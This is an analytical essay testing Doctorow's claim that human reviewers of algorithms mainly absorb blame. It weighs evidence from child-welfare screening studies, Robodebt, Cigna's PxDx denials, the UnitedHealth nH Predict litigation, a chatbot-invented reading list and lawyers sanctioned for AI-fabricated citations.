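Workers were correcting for the fault, although nobody had told them about it. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Of the families they then visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

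Workers did less well when the tool exaggerated the risk. They screened in 66% of all cases the tool flagged for a default investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Some of the mistakenly flagged cases may have deserved a visit anyway, since most of the errors were small. Below the highest scores, an exaggerated score made little difference to what workers did. Workers were much better at noticing children the tool had missed than at sparing families it had wrongly flagged, and Doctorow worries mainly about the wrongly flagged families.

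De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers resisted as well as they did because they could still read the original records and the details of the call, and had done the job before the tool existed. The tool also didn't explain its score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the records themselves.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions without scores. As those colleagues retire, the county may lose the people best able to disagree with the tool. This fits Doctorow's warning that reviewers get out of practice, except that the newer workers never practised making these decisions without the tool.

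On race, Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every family with a high score. Their first analysis found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children under the algorithm alone, and 9 points when workers made the decisions. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

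| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held up in the second analysis, but another result reversed. The first analysis had found the algorithm alone 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, and the second found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

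The table also makes the workers' achievement look more modest, because they made almost the same decisions overall as before, and the large improvement is over the algorithm deciding alone, which nobody had proposed. The algorithm alone would also have had far more families of both races investigated, so part of its racial gap may come from where the researchers set the cut-off. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one worker whose reasoning shows how an override can reduce a disparity without anyone aiming to. The worker looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant.

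Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) give the algorithm more of the credit in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They object that the comparison with an algorithm acting alone is "purely theoretical", and instead compare reports from before and after the tool was introduced, between 2010 and 2020. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points and cut the gap in removals from home by about half. The effects were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the tool sets a default. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

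The two studies are compatible, since one tests whether workers improve on the algorithm and the other tests whether the algorithm improves on workers. Human overrides did not worsen racial disparities in either study, though they seem to have done so in Kentucky.

The best evidence on whether any of this helps children comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in another American county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose the reports for which workers could see a similar score. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and could ignore the score, though they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access. With the score available, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%, although the teams sent out no more investigators than before.

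The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score let them concentrate on what had changed instead of digging through a family's history. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate comes from a simulation, because the law did not allow them to test an algorithm without people. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about race. The study is also part of a research programme led by two of the tool's developers.

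These results refute Doctorow's general claim that human oversight of algorithms has been tested and doesn't work. They are less damaging to his wider argument, because the workers in the trial were much closer to his centaurs than to his reverse centaurs. They examined the case themselves, used the score as one more piece of information, and talked it over with colleagues. Nobody had cut the staff and left one person to approve the machine's decisions, so the trial doesn't support buying the software for that purpose.

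### Is shifting the blame the purpose?

Green and Doctorow draw different conclusions from the failures of human review. Green argues that human review gives controversial algorithms legitimacy. A government can answer critics of an algorithm by promising that a person will check every decision, which ends the argument without fixing the algorithm. In the passage quoted in Pluralistic, Green says this lets governments and vendors "have it both ways", because they advertise the algorithm as better than people and then point to the human reviewers when someone objects. This can happen without anyone intending it, since legislators may sincerely believe that the reviewer will catch the errors.

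With the phrase "feature and not a bug", Doctorow suggests that officials may want a reviewer because the reviewer will take the blame. To show this, we would need to know what the officials knew. If they were warned in a memo that reviewers could not catch errors at the planned pace, but made them sign anyway, that would be strong evidence. So would a contract that moved liability from the vendor to the reviewer, or a habit of disciplining reviewers while leaving the software unchanged. The post contains no such evidence and shows only that officials had a motive, since they could benefit from the arrangement.

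In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Before patients receive certain treatments, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for them, and the companies earn a share of the money that their refusals save. A qualified clinician must make every decision to refuse. Doctorow would expect the clinician to approve what the software recommends and be held responsible for it afterwards. The payment scheme makes this a reasonable worry, but finding out whether he is right will require records of how long clinicians spend on each case and who is held responsible for wrongful refusals.

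### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Doctorow covered at Boing Boing, a blog he used to co-edit, is a harder test of his argument because so few people were in the loop. From 2015 the government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave only yearly totals, so the system often divided the total evenly across the year.

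If someone was unemployed for the first half of the year and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight, averaging makes it look as though they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they correctly reported earning nothing. The system would then calculate a debt they did not owe.

Compliance officers had previously investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for missing details. The automated scheme removed most of that work and required recipients to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

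In its July 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible. In a chapter that it kept sealed, it referred people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

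Robodebt was closer to Davies's accountability sink than to a moral crumple zone, because the recipients suffered and no reviewer took the blame for the system. For several years, recipients' complaints changed very little. Some staff also noticed the errors. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors about the false debts, but they carried on. A human check would probably have prevented many of these errors, so Robodebt is a poor argument for taking people out of the loop. It also shows that noticing an error does little good if the worker has no power to stop it.

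The case shows what evidence of intent looks like. Officials received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would require a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said it would not. Investigators with the power to demand documents and question ministers established this. This is evidence that officials concealed a legal problem, but it doesn't show that anyone planned to blame a subordinate.

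### What to require instead

Doctorow's post leaves out the remedy Green's paper proposes, institutional oversight, which moves the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to produce evidence that they can oversee the algorithm effectively. It would then have to publish its case and win approval through a democratic process.

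Under such a rule, London's police would have had to show that officers could tell a good match from a bad one before using facial recognition on the street, and 14 wrong stops out of 22 would have made that difficult. A child protection agency could cite the trial by Grimon and Mills if it planned to use the score in the same way. Publishing the legal basis for Robodebt in 2015 might have stopped the scheme, but officials who were prepared to mislead Cabinet might have misled a public review too. So Green's remedy needs an outside body that can demand the documents and refuse permission.

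In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that legislators often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person is for. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old way of dividing work according to what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees that an algorithm lacks some human ability and adds a human to supply it, without asking how the two will work together. They distinguish nine kinds of role for the human. Besides correcting errors, a person may be there to take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of whoever it affects, or slow things down.

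One of the nine roles is to be accountable. Doctorow treats this as the hidden function of the human in the loop, but a law could assign it openly. There is nothing wrong with making an official answer for a decision, but it becomes unfair when the official has neither the time nor the authority to change it. Each role needs different working conditions. Someone who explains a refusal to a claimant has to understand the case and be available to talk, but doesn't need to be good at spotting rare errors. Someone who checks for errors needs time and independent information, as the Allegheny workers had.

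Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. Article 14 of the final Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in welfare and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

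Under the Article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much if Doctorow is right that the bias persists in people who know about it and have been trained to avoid it. A stricter rule, close to what Green wants, would make the developer or the agency test whether overseers catch the system's errors. When the Act was adopted in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027.

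## Doctors, freelancers and lawyers who sign for a machine's output

The government cases contain few signs of reviewers taking the blame for an algorithm. Doctorow's claim about blame is more likely to hold for insurance doctors, freelance writers and lawyers, because they sign their own names to a machine's output. For each group, we need to know how much control the signer had, who chose the tool and the pace, who was harmed, and who was penalized.

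### Cigna's batches of denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, met this requirement. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The company called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

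Former employees said the medical directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee said. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken roughly 40 hours at the average speed.

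The documents also show why Cigna wanted the reviews to be so fast. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost. Doctorow's premise about money therefore holds for small claims, because Cigna could save money on them only if its doctors did not check them properly.

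His premises about attention matter much less here, because these doctors had almost nothing to look at. Even a perfectly alert doctor could not have found a mistake that was visible only in the patient's file.

One such patient was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was "not medically necessary". He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

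Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny any patient care, since the review takes place after the treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides set out their cases, Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. The former executive who built the system told ProPublica that it only found claims Cigna already had a right to refuse. That may be true of many of them, since a longer review wouldn't make a policy cover a test it excludes, but it wasn't true of van Terheyden's claim.

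### The doctor who took too long

Doctorow's Pluralistic post *Cigna's nopeinator* (29 April 2024) has the subtitle "When computer says no, doctors are the moral crumple-zone." Most of it is about Debby Day, a Cigna medical director whose story had just appeared in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). The files that Day complained about came from nurses in the Philippines, not from an algorithm. A nurse could approve a payment, but a doctor had to sign a denial. Doctorow knows this and uses her story as a warning, because he thinks Cigna will eventually replace the nurses with software and keep the doctors to sign.

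Day found serious mistakes in the files. One nurse had entered a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient with an injured hip. Day caught these errors by taking the time to read the records and the medical literature, while Cigna measured how long she took.

A monthly dashboard gave each type of case a "handle time", such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Rucker and Armstrong reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed by multiplying the number of cases by the handle time and dividing by the hours worked. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each four-minute case will finish 48 in an eight-hour day and score 40%. In October 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. For four-minute cases, that means finishing 84 a day, or spending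 less than six minutes on each.

Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it doesn't allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It denied that pay depended on handle times, although Day's manager had told her in a 2019 email that transaction volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. It also argued that pressure to work quickly gives doctors no reason to deny claims, because approving everything would be quicker. Another former medical director disagreed, because the nurses supplied wording for a denial that a doctor who agreed with them could paste in before moving on.

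Doctorow gets some details wrong. He writes that Day held the job for 20 years, but she started in November 2005 and decided to retire in the spring of 2022. He also puts the target time for many drug requests at under two minutes, when most had two to five. He writes that Cigna forced Day out, which is a defensible description because she decided to retire after the threat of dismissal, a breakdown and a period of leave, but the description is his rather than hers.

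These errors don't affect his point about pace. Day's case supports that point better than anything in his posts on radiology, because she could do the job well and her employer treated doing it well as poor performance.

But her case doesn't show that doctors took the blame. Cigna threatened to fire Day for being slow, and nobody accused her of approving a wrongful denial. The doctors who signed PxDx denials got some unwelcome publicity, since ProPublica named several of them. But the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna to demand answers, ProPublica reported, and the patients who went to court sued Cigna too. Neither Doctorow nor ProPublica reports that any of the doctors was sued, disciplined or dismissed over a PxDx denial. The doctors had very little control, which is Elish's first condition for a moral crumple zone, but almost all the blame, her second condition, went to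 the company.

The doctors' signatures allowed Cigna to say that a physician had reviewed each claim, as state law required. This is useful to an insurer even if nobody blames the physician. A doctor who signs on these terms is part of an accountability sink in Davies's sense. The patient gets a letter from a named doctor who never saw the file, and most patients give up.

### Where the lawsuits stand

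Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd ruled on the company's motion to dismiss in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict it.

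Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to the money. He allowed some of them to argue that Cigna had broken its duty to its members. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News reports that he thought letting an algorithm decide as long as "a medical director pushes the button" would conflict with the plain language of the plan. This is the closest a court has come to Doctorow's view of the human in the loop. But at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' main allegations are true, and Cigna still contests them. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

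In August 2026 the two sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to dismiss Abdulhussein Abbas from the case, which leaves two named plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone whose claims PxDx had denied. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

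The suit against UnitedHealth concerns a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in its database and predicts how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) writes that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, adds that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

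The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People often cite the 90% as the tool's overall error rate, but it covers only appealed denials. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower than 90%, though still high enough to matter.

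UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make them, and the surviving legal claims are about whether it kept that promise. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that if UnitedHealth broke it, every member overpaid, including those who never had a claim refused, because the price of their plans included a human review they did not get.

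The next stage of this case may produce the evidence that Doctorow's argument lacks. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether the tool was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the machine. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

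### Would SB 1120 have stopped PxDx?

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software, including AI, from denying, delaying or modifying health care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may do that.

Such a rule would have changed very little at Cigna, because California already had one. The plaintiffs cited it in their June 2024 complaint, before SB 1120 passed. Cigna says it complied because a doctor signed every denial.

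SB 1120 usefully requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. The software must also use those individual circumstances and may not rely only on group data. A system that matches two codes and sends the result to a doctor who never opens the file would have trouble meeting this standard. Denying that PxDx is an algorithm would not exempt Cigna, because the law also covers any "other software tool".

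SB 1120 would probably have outlawed PxDx in the form ProPublica described, provided that a regulator checked. But it sets no minimum time for a review and does not restrict quotas. An insurer could give each doctor a summary of the patient's history and twenty seconds to read it, and the state would have to argue about whether that counts as considering the history. Many patients also fall outside the law. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company like Cigna only to run the plan, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

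### A reading list of books that don't exist

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer supplement from King Features, a division of the media company Hearst. It recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist, though most of the authors it named were real. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who wrote the list, had used a chatbot and not checked the titles.

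Doctorow draws on reporting by Jason Koebler of 404 Media, who noticed that one man had written almost all of the 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had worked on similar lists in a team of three, with an experienced journalist in charge and fact-checkers reviewing their work. Doctorow concludes that one writer could not have done so much work without AI. He writes that the freelancer's real job was to be the AI's accountability sink: "he was being paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes."

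Buscaglia told 404 Media that the mistake was entirely his fault, and King Features stopped working with him. The newspapers were embarrassed too, but the *Sun-Times* could say that its newsroom had not produced the supplement, and King Features could say that he had broken its rule against using AI to create content. This is a much better example than Cigna of blame landing on one person at the bottom.

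By Doctorow's own test, however, which depends on who chooses the tool and who sets the pace, Buscaglia was half a centaur. Doctorow admits that we don't know whether anyone told Buscaglia to use AI, and if King Features is right about its rule, he chose the tool against the company's wishes. He could also have caught the error easily, since searching for 15 titles takes a few minutes, and he said he normally checked such material.

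His workload is the best argument on the other side. If a publisher bans AI and then commissions more work than one person can do without it, the ban mainly protects the publisher. The freelancer must miss the deadline or break the rule, and if he breaks it, he gets the blame when something goes wrong. To establish that this happened, we would need to know what King Features paid, how much time it allowed, and whether its editors realised how the work was getting done. Without that, "paid to take the blame" describes the result of the arrangement, but we can't say anyone intended it, because a company can get the same result just by buying content as cheaply as possible and not asking how it was made.

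### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers have even more control. When a chatbot invents a court decision, it usually gives it a plausible name and reference number, as Doctorow would expect, but a lawyer can check whether the case exists by looking up the reference in a legal database. Other errors take longer to find. For example, a chatbot may misstate what the judge decided in a real case, and the lawyer has to read the decision to catch the mistake.

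The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court filings with errors of both kinds. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used it to examine 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which lawyers were suspected or found to have relied on AI. Half of the 129 firms and public offices involved were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The tool was identified in 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT. The database also listed 160 American cases in which people without a lawyer had filed the errors.

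Most American law practices are small, so these figures don't show that lawyers in small practices are more careless than others. But a lawyer working alone has no manager setting the pace from a dashboard. Pfefferkorn sympathises with such lawyers, who have heavy caseloads and little help, though the pressure on them comes from clients and the need to earn a living, and they remain free to decide how to use the tool. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days, and it is hard to plead ignorance the second time.

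*Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, shows how a court divides the blame inside a larger firm. Butler Snow was defending the state's former prison commissioner against a prisoner who had been stabbed repeatedly. One of its lawyers drafted two motions, and a partner added supporting citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Neither the first lawyer, who filed the motions, nor the head of their practice group, whose name was also on them, checked the citations. The prisoner's lawyers discovered that some of the cited cases did not exist.

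In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give a copy of her order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in their other cases. She thought a fine would be too weak, since fines had not stopped other lawyers from doing the same thing. She did not punish the firm, which had a policy against using AI for research without approval.

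This case only superficially resembles a moral crumple zone. The individuals were punished and the organisation was not, but the partner chose to use ChatGPT in breach of the policy, and any of the three lawyers could have looked up the citations. The lawyer who drafted the motions has the best excuse, because the false citations came from a more senior colleague, but he still signed a statement to a court without checking it.

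Judges sometimes penalize the firm as well as the lawyer. A partner at Goldberg Segalla used ChatGPT for a motion that cited a nonexistent case. The firm was defending the Chicago Housing Authority after a jury awarded about $24 million over lead paint in the authority's apartments. The firm dismissed her and said she had broken its ban on AI, but the judge ordered the firm to pay more than the partner had to. This seems to conflict with the idea that the person nearest the machine absorbs all of the blame, though she also lost her job.

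Doctorow's argument would apply much better to a junior lawyer whose firm had bought an AI system, cut the research staff and demanded six briefs a day. That lawyer would not have chosen the tool or the pace but would still have to sign the briefs. Pfefferkorn's figures don't show how often this happens, because court orders usually record who signed a filing but seldom how much time they had.

Pfefferkorn points out that some legal research tools advertised as free of invented citations produced many errors, and tools from the two main legal publishers, Westlaw and LexisNexis, appear in her data. A lawyer who trusted one of these has a better excuse than one who trusted ChatGPT, but courts still punish the lawyer, and the vendor isn't a party to the case. To that extent, the lawyer who signs does protect the technology, as in Elish's metaphor.

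### Control and punishment

| Signer | Control over the error | Who chose the tool and the pace | Who was harmed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctors using PxDx | Very little without the patient's file | Cigna | Patients | Mostly patients; Cigna faces lawsuits |
| Marco Buscaglia | Could look up every title, but had a heavy workload | He apparently chose the tool; the workload came with the job | Readers and newspapers | Buscaglia, who lost the work |
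| Lawyers in the sanctions cases | Could look up every citation | Usually the lawyer | Clients, opponents and courts | The lawyers, and sometimes their firms |

In these cases the people with the least control suffered the least, whereas Doctorow's argument implies the opposite. The legal meaning of a signature may explain this. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court personally certifies having made a reasonable inquiry, so the judge can punish the lawyer. An insurer's doctor signs for the company, and the patient sues the company.

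If that is right, making insurance doctors personally liable for wrongful denials would be a mistake unless they also got more time and access to the files. Liability alone would put a doctor with a thousand denials to sign in a morning in the position Doctorow describes.
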